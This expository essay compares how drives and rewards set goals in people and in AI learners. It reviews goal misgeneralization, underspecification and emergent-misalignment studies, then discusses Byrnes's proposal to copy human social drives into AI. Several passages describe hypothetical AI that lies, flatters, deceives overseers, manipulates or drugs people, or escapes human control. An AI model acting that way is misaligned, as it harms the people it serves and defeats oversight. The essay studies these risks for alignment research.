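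Schwartz (2014) argues in *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture* that if values vary much more within countries than between them, a culture cannot consist of values that its members share, as is usually assumed. He proposes treating culture as a system of norms that underlies how a society works, whether or not individuals hold the corresponding values. In the two villages, that system would be the pattern of approval. Every child in village B meets the same pattern, but some still care more about prayer than others.

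### Byrnes's rule of thumb

Byrnes takes variation within a culture as a sign of an innate drive and variation between cultures as a sign of a learned norm, though he allows for exceptions. He expects people in the same culture to differ because every drive needs a setting that converts its output into reward. For example, if a thought gives someone X units of evidence that other people think well of them, the drive turns this into F × X units of reward, and people inherit different values of F.

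Byrnes says his own children hardly seem to want food when they are hungry and just get crankier. When a commenter reported feeling no emotions about status, Byrnes suggested that the commenter's F was very low.

The commenter, whose children also react mildly to many things, suspected a weaker response to sensations in general. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by checking whether people who are indifferent to status are also unusually indifferent to hunger and pain.

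Some of Miller's evidence fits Byrnes's preference for explaining personality by the strength of drives. The Big Five personality traits are about 40% heritable, according to a meta-analysis of 134 studies that Miller cites. Extraverts, for example, seem to find company more rewarding than other people do. Some differences also appear before culture has had much time to influence people. According to *Genes influence infants' preference to look at faces*, the researchers' own account of a twin study, genes helped explain how much infants preferred looking at faces on a screen, but not how much they preferred looking at a car. An infant who looks at faces more will have more chances to learn what other people feel, so a small inborn difference could grow.

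The rule fails when a habit benefits some people and not others. Tybur and colleagues mention a suggestion that attractive or physically strong people tend to be more outgoing because being outgoing brings them more benefits. If that is right, two women with identical drives could learn to value company to different degrees because strangers treat them differently. Looks are partly genetic, so a twin study would find that the love of company is heritable, but it would not show that other people's reactions produced it.

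Preferences for faces are a different kind of exception. Attraction surely involves an innate drive, but people in the same culture disagree about which faces are attractive, and their disagreement seems to come mainly from experience. Chance can also lead people with the same drives to different targets, as it did the children in the evenly balanced village who settled on whichever activity first won them approval.

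The other half of the rule has exceptions too. Many people of East Asian descent carry a gene variant that causes flushing and nausea when they drink alcohol, so a difference in drinking between two countries may be partly innate. Tooby and Cosmides's jukeboxes would also play different tunes in different places without anyone learning a norm. The rule seems most useful for judging whether a drive lies behind something everybody has the chance to want.

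### Separating chance from experience

In most of these studies, e² is large, but it is only the variation left after researchers subtract the effects of genes and the home. It includes the effects of experience, chance and measurement error. Measurement error is the easiest of these to remove, because researchers can ask the same people twice. Suppose that in the invented study of admiration, people's answers on two occasions correlate at 0.80. Then 0.20 of the variation is measurement error, and removing it lowers e² from 0.55 to 0.35.

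To divide the remaining 0.35, researchers would have to control what the twins experience. They could recruit several hundred pairs of young identical twins who had never played cricket or sung in a choir. They would randomly send both twins to cricket in some pairs, both to the choir in others, and one to each in the rest. Two years later, every child could choose freely between the two. If twins who had done different activities differed more in what they wanted than twins who had done the same one, the extra difference would be the effect of that experience. Any difference between twins who had done the same activity, after allowing for noise, would set only an upper limit on chance, because two children in the same team still make different friends.

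Animal experiments can match genes and upbringing more closely than human studies can. Amazon mollies are small fish whose daughters are clones of their mothers. David Bierbach, Kate Laskowski and Max Wolf put newborn mollies alone into near-identical tanks and reported in 2017 that the fish still developed consistent differences in activity. So individuals can differ even when their genes and surroundings are almost the same. But activity is closer to temperament than to a target, and because the fish lived alone, the experiment couldn't test a drive to impress others.

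Researchers could test the effect of early luck by assigning some of it at random to twin children who are learning cricket. In the first week, a coach would toss a coin to decide which twin in each pair gets easy balls and which gets difficult ones, and would then treat both exactly alike. If the twins who got easy balls still cared more about cricket two years later, early accidents would be a plausible reason why people with the same drives and upbringing end up wanting different things. If the difference disappeared within a few months, researchers would have to look for the cause in longer-lasting experiences.

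## Whether the same reward gives artificial learners the same goal

A programmer can train the same artificial learner as often as the computing budget allows, which no experimenter can do with a child. Two copies can start identical, earn rewards for the same thing, and differ only in one detail, such as the order of their lessons. This separates experience from chance more cleanly than a coin toss among young cricketers could.

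Most of these learners are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The weights usually start random, and training adjusts them a little after each mistake or reward. The computer generates its random choices from a number called the seed, so if researchers change only the seed between training runs, the runs differ only by chance. When researchers say that a network has a goal, they mean that it keeps working towards some outcome when its surroundings change, not that it feels a desire.

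### What a reward leaves undecided

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on new data similar to the training data. They retrained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. They then gave the models stress tests, which cover situations that ordinary testing leaves out. In every application, they found models that did about equally well on the ordinary test but performed differently on the stress tests.

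A flaw in the data would have made all the copies fail in the same way. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, and any good learner would have picked up that clue from the same photographs. When copies fail in different ways, the data must have allowed more than one solution.

An example with invented numbers shows how the same reward can give two learners different goals. A learner in a game earns 10 points for reaching a coin, and the coin always lies beside a wall. The learner values a place by adding c points if it has a coin and w points if it has a wall, so any values with c + w = 10 predict the reward perfectly. Each mistake changes c and w by the same amount, so the gap between them never changes. A learner that starts with c = 2 and w = 0 ends with c = 6 and w = 4, while one that starts with c = 0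 and w = 2 ends with c = 4 and w = 6. Both play perfectly until somebody moves the coin away from the wall, and then the first heads for the coin and the second for the wall.

If the wall is easier to notice and registers twice as strongly, the value of a place becomes c + 2w, and each mistake changes w twice as much as c. If both start at zero, w is always 2c, so learning stops when 5c = 10. The coin then contributes 2 points and the wall 8. Small differences at the start now hardly matter, and nearly every copy heads for the wall. Luck can therefore decide a learner's target when two features are about equally easy to learn. When one is much easier, the copies will learn the same target, though it may be the wrong one.

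### A hundred copies of one language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies began with the same weights from earlier training on text. They differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of a small added component that turned BERT's output into an answer.

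On ordinary test questions the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then used pairs in which the first sentence contains all the words of the second but does not imply it, so a copy that says yes whenever the words match gets them wrong. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that did relatively well used grammar, while the others treated a sentence more or less as an unordered collection of words.

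The copies are like two sisters who do equally well at school but have drawn different rules from the same lessons. Their earlier training corresponds to a shared upbringing, and the order of examples to small accidents. But the copies only learned to label sentences and did not pursue goals, so researchers need learners that act to study goals.

### The coin and the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that lead to reward. In the video game CoinRun, an agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

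The agent still picked up many coins, but only because they were in its way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%, and it ran past coins it could have collected.

The wrong goal appeared with several different seeds, as the example of the easily noticed wall would predict, but changing the agents' experience had a large effect. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for it. Those were the only levels where going for the coin could differ from going to the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere. But a little variety is not always enough. In a maze with a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, agents kept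 heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so more keys always helped. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held.

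The agent seems to have come to value keys much as the pious woman, in Byrnes's account, came to value piety. But the agent had stopped learning before the test began, whereas people keep learning all their lives. An agent that kept learning would discover that the extra keys earned no reward and, like the emigrant cricketer, might lose interest.

An agent may also not have a single goal. The agents in CoinRun had one part that estimated how good each situation was and another that chose what to do. The first part gave the highest value to standing beside the end wall, but when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the second part moved the agent straight through it in all 114 trials.

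### Changing nothing but the seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It picked the gem 89% of the time, which suggests it had learned to look for a colour rather than a shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze that cut training from 40 hours to 40 minutes, so they could repeat the experiment many times (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

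Ramanauskas and Şimşek first trained 100 agents with different random seeds. Most preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before, but when offered the gem and a green line, many chose the line while others still chose the gem. The agents received the picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent could solve the training task using either channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that the agents were mostly choosing by channel, and that their apparent preference for gems or lines followed from which channel they had arbitrarily come to use. When the researchers removed the patterned backgrounds, which had probably made one channel easier to use, the agents split roughly evenly between red lines and green ones.

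A few agents developed unusual habits. Of 512 agents that learned to find a white line, only one navigated competently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when the lines were red, green or blue, but readily went to purple ones.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek loosely compare an agent's starting weights to genes and its training mazes to an environment. The comparison is weak because the seed changed both the weights and the mazes, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, whereas twin studies try to separate the effects of genes and environment. Random weights also differ from genes because they contain no inherited instructions. They are more like the accidents of development that might make cloned fish differ in identical tanks.

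### Language models trained more than once

The AI systems that most people use are large language models. Developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then adjust them with chosen examples or rewards (post-training or fine-tuning). Repeating both stages hundreds of times would cost too much, so the evidence on current models comes from small models or from a handful of runs.

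Chance may matter less in larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models trained with different seeds disagreed about the next word in a text. Early in training the models became much more alike, then they moved sharply apart, and later they slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never did. However, models agreed less about rare words than about common ones, and similar predictions don't show that models have similar values.

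When researchers repeat only the fine-tuning, the direction of a change is usually more reliable than its size. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five copies of each combination of model and training data, which differed only in their random seed. Fine-tuning made every combination more willing to give harmful answers, but in the most extreme case a copy's score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that training a model to answer in a particular style also made its answers more stereotyped. The increase was 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points across three seeds, and only the first was clearly different from zero.

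The best recent evidence about values comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They took survey questions on which two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually give different answers. From these they built 11 sets of training examples, in which one group's majority answer made up anywhere from 0% to 100% of the answers. After training, they counted how many of a model's answers matched each group, n₁ and n₂, and calculated

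agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with neither group. In the calculation with two villages, the average child's wish to play sport approached the share of approval that sport received. The models went beyond the matching share, scoring above 0.7 for agreement with a group that supplied 70% of the answers. This excess mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions the training had not covered, they favored the same group, but less strongly.

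Liu and colleagues also tested whether further training could undo a preference. They gave 11 copies of one model preferences that ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then trained each copy again. The results depended on the method:

| Further training | What the model learns from | Effect on the old preference |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to imitate | A roughly even mix of opinions removes it, whatever it was |
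| Direct preference optimization | Pairs of better and worse answers | An even mix leaves it almost intact, and a strong preference needs a clear majority of opposing answers |
| Group relative policy optimization | Rewards for its own answers | For some models no mix removes it |

If the emigrant cricketer were like these models, how quickly she gave up cricket would depend on how she learns as well as on what her new neighbours admire. The third method, which is the most like learning from approval, compares the rewards for several of the model's own answers, so it has little to compare when the model always gives the same answer. This may be why some old preferences survived, and it resembles the trap in the two villages, where children never retried what they had dropped. The comparison is limited, because the models' "values" are choices on a questionnaire with no drive behind them.

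The starting point can matter even when two learners have exactly the same experiences. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes two saved versions of one model, from different stages of its early training, that learned from the same recorded attempts with the same randomly assigned rewards but ended up with different results. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) suggests that on a narrow set of problems a random reward can strengthen whatever the model already tended to do. Indiscriminate praise might similarly strengthen a child's slight early preference for cricket, although these experiments concern how well models solve problems and not what they aim for.

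### Different lessons with the same result

Sometimes very different kinds of training produce similar behaviour. A model that learns to write insecure computer code may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappears if the trainers present the same code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that training on four unrelated kinds of harmful data used the same small pattern of activity, which was already present in the network. Blocking the pattern during training cut the rate of broadly harmful behaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model with no harmful training produced such behaviour at rates of up to 45.4%.

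One explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to imitate the many kinds of people who wrote its texts. As *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes this view, post-training then builds an assistant from fragments of those characters, and the assistant inherits some of their values. The model's readiness to connect a bad example with a bad character looks rather like prepared learning, such as rats' readiness to connect illness with a taste. But rats are born with this readiness, whereas the model gets it from what people wrote, so a model trained on other texts might respond differently.

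The convergence also has limits. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained copies of one model on six kinds of narrowly harmful data. Among the resulting models that gave harmful answers, some rated themselves as misaligned and others identified themselves as aligned. Asking a model about its values can therefore mislead, much as asking the pious woman why she prays might. *Open Character Training* (2025), which describes a method for giving models a chosen personality, avoids this problem by inferring a model's character from its choices.

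### Agents that enforce a taboo

Each agent in CoinRun was alone. To study norms, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, put several learners in one world and let them punish each other. The agents gathered berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 berry colours was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later, after which every berry was worth just 1 point. This delay made it hard for an agent to work out which berry had poisoned it.

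Agents could also fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. Köster and colleagues compared three kinds of world. The first had no rules. In the second, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent with a colour that the others could see, and anyone who punished a marked agent received 35 points, a net gain of 15. The third added a taboo on one harmless berry.

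Groups did better when the poisonous berry was taboo, since agents could learn to avoid it without discovering why it was harmful. In the middle stages of learning, they did better still with the pointless taboo as well, because agents had to learn how to punish and the extra rule gave them more practice. The version published in 2022, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, offers this as a reason human societies have so many rules that seem to serve no purpose.

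Like the Yasawa women's rules about fish, the taboo on poison protects those who could not easily trace an illness to its cause. But the agents avoided the forbidden berry because eating it led to fines, and they have nothing corresponding to disgust or a sense of purity. The experimenters also chose the taboos in advance. The study can therefore show why arbitrary rules might help a group, but not why one people forbids pork and another forbids beef.

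### Groups that invent their own norms

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the rules emerge. Each agent learned to predict, from a record of all the punishments in its group, the probability p that the group would punish what it was looking at. It also had a built-in reward for punishing as the group would:

- +α if it punished someone when p was at least 0.5
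- −β if it punished someone when p was below 0.5
- 0 if it did not punish

In the main experiments, β was twice α. The rule is fixed, but its content comes entirely from the learner's surroundings, as in Byrnes's account of admiration.

In one game, the agents could replant berries in red, green or blue, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. A group therefore did best by agreeing on one colour. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half got twice as much from green. Vinitsky and colleagues ran the game 20 times. Groups with the built-in motive were more likely to concentrate on one colour than groups without it, and they got more reward on average, even after counting the reward lost to punishment. But they did not all choose the same colour, and some settled on blue, which no agent preferred.

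The differences came from early accidents. If a few agents happened to plant blue berries and punish those who didn't, the others learned to predict this pattern and then to enforce it. Two human communities could have come to admire different things in a similar way, though these agents shared a rule about whom to punish, not whom to please. In the two-village calculation, the child developed her own taste by luck but could not change what the village approved of, whereas in this experiment luck determined what each group enforced.

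Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents more help than people get. They told every agent which events counted as punishment, which avoided the grounding problem. Agents also changed colour to show what they had last planted, and a shared record reported every punishment in the group. Agents that learned only from what they had seen themselves did worse, though still better than agents without the motive. The researchers also had to stop each agent's predictions from changing after 50 million steps because the early gains otherwise soon faded, whereas human norms last without such a freeze.

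It is also unclear whether people have a built-in motive to punish as their group does. Heyes thinks a simpler process explains much human enforcement. People tend to like what is familiar and feel uneasy about what is not, so they are friendlier to those who behave as expected. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* points out that punishment customs vary between societies and proposes that people learn them by watching others. If so, people may partly learn the motive that Vinitsky and colleagues wrote into their agents.

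### A test with a copied drive

None of these learners had a drive like Approval Reward. Researchers could build learners that do, and place them in two simulated villages of characters with faces, moods and opinions. Each learner would start with no concepts and one fixed rule that rewards it when a character who matters to it looks pleased while facing it. The characters would mostly admire sport in village A and prayer in village B.

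The researchers would then train many learners while changing one thing at a time: the starting weights, the order of events, the strength of the reward, or the village. As the purple-loving agent shows, a few dozen runs would not be enough. If one learner in 500 develops a very odd goal, the chance that n runs produce no such learner is (499/500)ⁿ. That is 82% for 100 runs and 5% for about 1,500.

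The researchers would first test what the learners choose to do when no one is watching and no rewards are available. If nearly all the learners in village A chose sport and nearly all those in village B chose prayer, the village would determine the target. If learners in the same village with different starting weights split evenly between the two activities, chance would determine it. The researchers could then move some learners to the other village, switch the rewards back on, and record how long the old interest lasted.

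The second test would separate a pleased face from a good opinion, as Langosco and colleagues separated the coin from the end of the level. One character would smile at the learner but speak badly of it to others, and another would frown out of habit but recommend it warmly. The village would also contain a screen full of smiling faces. A learner that sought out the frowning character would have acquired the general target that Byrnes describes, while one that sat in front of the screen would have acquired only the cue. If copies with the same drive in the same village split between the two, copying the drive would not reliably reproduce even the general target. If they all chose the screen, the drive would have consistently produced the wrong target, and the researchers could try adding a few insincere smiles during training, like the 2% of levels with a misplaced coin.

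The researchers should repeat the experiment with larger networks, since Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger language models agreed more closely. If the same were true of goals, small simulations would exaggerate the role of luck. If the larger networks' goals varied just as much, a good result from one trained copy would be weak evidence about the next, and the researchers would have to test each copy separately.

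## What copying human drives into an AI would require

The simulated villages would show how reliably one copied drive leads to one kind of goal, but a company building a human-like AI might not wait for the results. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes imagines that a research group has worked out how the cortex produces intelligence and has built a brain-like AI. The AI is already powerful, cares only about something like its reward, and lies whenever lying benefits it. Other groups are at most a year or two behind, the hardware is too cheap for governments to track, and attempts to halt such research have failed. The programmers ask Byrnes what reward function to write instead.

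He expects this situation to end in human extinction and is looking for the least hopeless plan. Researchers who doubt that advanced AI will need a brain-like design would reject his starting point.

### Why start from human drives

Byrnes argues that if people can bring about a good future, an AI similar enough to people presumably could too. If people can't, we are in trouble whatever the designers do. This leaves open how similar the AI would have to be. Human drives have always worked in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, and Byrnes warns against assuming that they would produce the same behaviour under other conditions.

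In his own theory, for example, how much someone's approval matters depends on bodily arousal, and it is unclear what would play that role in a machine without a heartbeat. Thinking speed could matter too. If an AI thought a hundred times as fast as a person and was praised once a day, it would do more than three months' worth of human thinking between praises, so it might learn about approval mostly by imagining it.

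Byrnes would also leave out some human drives, such as teenage angst and bloodlust. Because his proposed circuit makes an enemy's distress rewarding, he would permanently fix the setting that separates friends from enemies at "friend". An AI without spite could still stop a bully, because it would care about the victims. But on his account, people recognise a feeling in someone else by briefly activating their own concept of it, so leaving out a major emotion might make the AI worse at understanding others. He suggests that it may need a little spite, perhaps only during training. A reader of the notes doubted that anyone could separate the friend and enemy halves of the circuit, since whatever leads a learner to make allies probably also leads it to make enemies.

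The designers would also have to solve the grounding problem. They could give the AI feelings of its own and let it learn to recognise them in others, as Byrnes thinks people do. They could build in concepts of human feelings from the start. Or they could train it on many hours of video, then find the concepts of pleasure and distress in its network and label them by hand, which genes cannot do in people. Byrnes leans towards this last option, but he worries that the labels would go out of date as the AI learned more.

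Watching videos could teach the AI to care about people's feelings but not to want their approval, because nobody in a video is thinking about the AI. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes ties Approval Reward mainly to moments of mutual attention, so the AI would have to interact with people who react to it. Byrnes's most specific suggestion is ordinary conversation, in which someone gives the AI a problem and says "great!" when it solves it.

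### Whose approval, whose welfare and how much

Programmers could write software that recognises certain people on video and gives the AI its approval reward only for them. Byrnes remarks that parents, by contrast, can only watch as their teenagers come to admire terrible people. But whoever chose the AI's idols would also be choosing many of its norms. An AI that wanted only its developers' approval might be loyal to the company at everyone else's expense. If the two villages each raised an AI, one would probably look down on prayer and the other on sport.

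The designers would also have to decide which beings the AI should care about (its moral circle). Byrnes thinks people's innate detectors for other humans reliably lead them to care about their families and not about bacteria. People differ on cases in between, such as whether to care about the feelings of flies. They can also change their minds. Someone who regards bees as little machines may come to care about them after reading an essay or noticing that her friends do. People also have motives for not recognising someone's suffering, since shutting it out is often more comfortable.

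An AI might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or it might care so much about the "welfare" of teddy bears that it gave them resources that people needed. Byrnes would tune the detectors to people only and rely on people's own concern for animals to protect animals. The AI's treatment of animals would then depend on what the people it admires think of them, which could leave farm animals poorly protected.

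A reader pointed out that an AI's circle of concern could also fade gradually with geographic or ideological distance. If concern falls with the square of the distance, someone ten times as far away as a neighbour counts for a hundredth as much. If it falls with the fourth power, that person counts for a ten-thousandth as much, and the AI would let nearly 10,000 such people suffer to spare one neighbour the same harm. The two AIs would seem equally kind in tests that involved only neighbours.

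The strength of each drive matters as well. Sympathy alone would make the AI want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and Byrnes thinks a powerful AI with no other motive might strap everybody to tables and drip heroin into them. He relies on Approval Reward to prevent this, because it leads people to respect one another's wishes and take pride in following norms. He argues, while conceding that the reasoning is not conclusive, that some intermediate strength of sympathy should work, since very strong sympathy would override everything else and very weak sympathy would have no effect.

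Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI gets s units of reward for each unit of pleasure it causes and loses 1 unit in wounded pride when it overrides somebody's wishes. An ordinary kindness takes 0.1 units of effort and gives someone 2 units of pleasure, so the AI will do it only if 2s > 0.1, which means s > 0.05. Drugging someone against his will gives him P units of pleasure, so the AI will refrain only if Ps < 1, which means s < 1/P. If the best available drug gives 10 units, any s between 0.05 and 0.1 produces an AI that is kind and doesn't drug people against their will. If someone invents a drug that gives 20 units, s would have to be both above and below 0.05, so no value works.

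The AI's wounded pride might grow with the seriousness of the offence. If it grew as fast as the pleasure did, the range would stay open, but the designers would have to set that rate of growth correctly even for drugs that nobody had yet invented.

### Honesty from a dislike of confusion

Byrnes cares most about getting the AI to take pride in honesty. An AI that wanted people to like its advice could easily give them a plausible plan that would not work. AI safety experts constantly disagree about which plans would work, so bad plans evidently convince many of them.

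In the person-first route, the AI would come to value honesty because people it admires approve of honesty, much as Bob got his taste for wine from his friends. Byrnes expects this route to lead to flattery and deceit. For example, an AI could win Hugh's approval by looking honest. The AI constantly learns to predict what will happen next, and how honest it seems predicts Hugh's immediate reaction better than how honest it is. Programmers could try to freeze the AI's motives after it had learned good ways of earning approval and before it learned sneaky ones, but Byrnes doubts that it would learn them in that order.

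Byrnes prefers the desire-first route, in which programmers would make confusion unpleasant for the AI and understanding delightful. The AI would then be excited by people who explain things clearly, come to admire them, and take pride in being like them. Disliking confusion would not make the AI safe by itself, because any competent schemer wants to understand its situation. Byrnes wants the AI to take pride in telling others the truth as clearly as possible.

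Byrnes's evidence is mainly his own case. He calls his scrupulousness about honesty neurotic, and all his major hobbies since childhood have involved sharing things he thinks he has figured out. He admits that he probably likes the idea partly because it is familiar. But a spy or a poker player may hate confusion just as much and feel no urge to share what they learn. Byrnes would need to explain why the same dislike leads some people to candour and others to secrecy, and he has not yet worked out the mental cross-talk that is supposed to connect dislike of confusion with candour.

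He also notes that the plan is so roundabout that somebody who knew all about algorithms and nothing about people would never suggest it as a way to produce honesty. He finds this frightening, because such a complicated arrangement might break in new conditions, but also encouraging, because there may be a simpler, undiscovered principle behind it.

The result would be what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would have read-only access to every book and website, think about how to protect the world from out-of-control AI, and tell people its conclusions. He compares this with other motives a designer might choose:

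| What the AI wants | Byrnes's main worry |
|---|---|
| To work out the truth and tell people | People may not believe it or act on its advice |
| To work out the truth and act on it alone | It would escape human control, so its idea of a good future would have to be almost exactly right |
| To help people with whatever they are doing | It would flatter them, and few of them are working on the dangers of AI |
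| To solve one technical problem | He knows of no single problem whose solution would be enough |

Byrnes thinks most people don't regard someone who keeps pressing an unwelcome point as helpful. An AI that was proud of its helpfulness would therefore learn to drop the subject, even though wanting to be helpful sounds safer than wanting to be right. He calls the truth-seeking AI his favourite plan, though he also says he hates it and expects it to fail.

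### Power and drifting values

Byrnes long wondered whether human decency depends on the risk of getting caught. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures somebody finding out and feels ashamed. A vastly superior AI could devise undetectable lies, so it might never picture being found out. In that case, people could use approval to keep one another in line only while they had roughly equal power. Worse, an AI that simply wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. It would satisfy its drive without doing anything admirable, much as sucralose tastes sweet without supplying sugar's calories.

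On reflection, Byrnes thinks that imagining getting caught misled him about his own motives. He worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, yet publicly disagreeing with someone and annoying them barely bothers him if he is sure he is right. He concludes that he is protecting his image of himself as honest and correct, which does not depend on other people's power over him. The reader who raised graded circles was not convinced, because someone who is sure he is right may also expect others to agree eventually. Byrnes now thinks that virtue can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a mind set up in a particular way.

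He is also unsure how long the AI should keep learning what is good. Suppose it learns from labels that mark acts as honest or dishonest. If it never stops, it will eventually reach situations, perhaps created by new technology, in which the labels reward the wrong thing. If it does stop, its old lessons will gradually lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes. Animals and people run similar risks, since a gosling that stops learning after a few hours may follow a boot, and a cricketer who emigrates and keeps learning may stop loving cricket.

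A similar dilemma applies to particular values. If designers permanently fix the belief that torture is wrong, they may rule out moral progress and end up with a rule that fails in a world nobody foresaw. If they don't, they can't tell what the AI will eventually want. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable and went back and forth between them for a long time. He now leans towards leaving the AI's learning and values open, because human societies have always lived that way, and he hopes the AI would use foresight to protect what matters to it. One reader proposed an AI that predicts where a change in its values would lead and refuses any change that would end in torture.

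The AI would also have to use its foresight to guard against slow drift in people's norms. If it wanted people to feel pleasure but also to follow their norms, it might shift those norms a little each year until people no longer objected to the heroin. Byrnes thinks an AI that took pride in respecting people would notice the pattern and dislike it. Human customs drift because nobody is in charge of them, whereas he expects a single AI to end up in charge and able to plan. Being able to plan only helps if the AI cares enough about where the norms are heading, which is in doubt.

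### How the three views would judge the plan

Those who think that drives leave their targets largely unspecified would be the most sceptical of copying human drives into an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares's sucralose example is about humans, so an AI with a perfect copy of human drives would also tend to find strange new ways of satisfying them. A far more capable AI would find stranger ones sooner. Writers who stress culture would object that decent behaviour may owe more to upbringing than to any brain circuit, if Heyes is right that children get their distinctively human abilities from other people. Upbringing is also the vaguest part of Byrnes's plan.

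An evolutionary psychologist might object that the plan copies too little. If drives work together with inherited expectations about friends, rivals and cheats, an AI that starts without any concepts would have the reward but not the expectations that normally guide it. Byrnes guesses that writing those expectations in by hand makes little sense, because the hard part is connecting a concept to everything else the AI sees and knows, and the AI has to learn those connections. If Tyre is right that evolution aimed people accurately at status, a faithful copy of the drive would aim an AI at status too, which is one of the outcomes Byrnes fears most.

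Copying human drives into an AI looks most promising to people who think, like Byrnes, that a drive is a fixed rule whose content comes from its surroundings, since designers can choose both the rule and the surroundings. But they disagree about how well the content would carry over to new situations. Pope and Turner argue that values become active in circumstances like those in which they formed, so an AI that learned honesty in conversation might not apply it when running a factory. Cannell agrees that an AI would need something like innate empathy, but he warned in an exchange with Byrnes that the empathy circuit relies on a learned understanding of other minds and is probably more fragile than the machinery for curiosity and control, so an AI's competence could develop faster than its kindness.

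### The argument from raising children

Byrnes can't predict what the AI would end up wanting, but he argues that nobody can predict what the next generation will want either, and most people are still content to leave the future to their children. He suggests we could likewise give an AI drives that we are happy with, let it learn and reflect, and accept whatever it came to value. Designers might even do better than parents, because they could edit the source code to turn down the AI's craving for status.

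The comparison with raising children is weakest on the most important point, whether mistakes can be corrected. In a discussion with Byrnes, one critic said that he was happy to trust the next generation only because it could not do anything irreversible. Until now, people have been able to correct many of their parents' mistakes, but an AI in sole control could make its values permanent. Byrnes agrees that this would be a single point of failure for the whole future, and defends the plan only as the least bad option because he doubts that anyone can prevent such an AI from arising. Parents also have less to get right, since children are born with drives that people have lived with for a very long time, and the rest of society can restrain a child who turns out badly.

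The critic also doubted that an AI would reach conclusions we like just because it reasoned as people do. After long reflection, AIs might decide to cooperate with one another, since they would all be powerful, and to ignore us. Byrnes answered that reasoning starts from what someone already wants. A future without friendship or compassion seems bad in itself to nearly everyone, and he expects an AI with the same feelings to agree. That leaves the moral circle problem of whether the AI would feel friendship for people or only for other AIs.

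A harder objection is that human drives already produce cruelty, and not only in a few damaged people. Leaving out spite would remove the pleasure of hurting enemies, and a well-chosen moral circle might prevent indifference, but neither would stop people from being cruel because their friends admire it. On Byrnes's theory, Approval Reward would make a boy proud of beating up outsiders if his idols admired him for it, just as it makes other boys proud of their cricket. So designers cannot remove this kind of cruelty by deleting a drive, and would have to rely on their choice of idols, or on a desire-first pride strong enough to resist the idols' influence.

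Byrnes accepts that some people make the future better and others make it worse, so he wants to study how people turn out differently. He compares genes to an AI's source code and an adult's character to the trained system. With a detailed theory connecting genes to character, programmers could learn which settings tend to produce sincere people. He plans to start with research on personality.

### How exact the target would have to be

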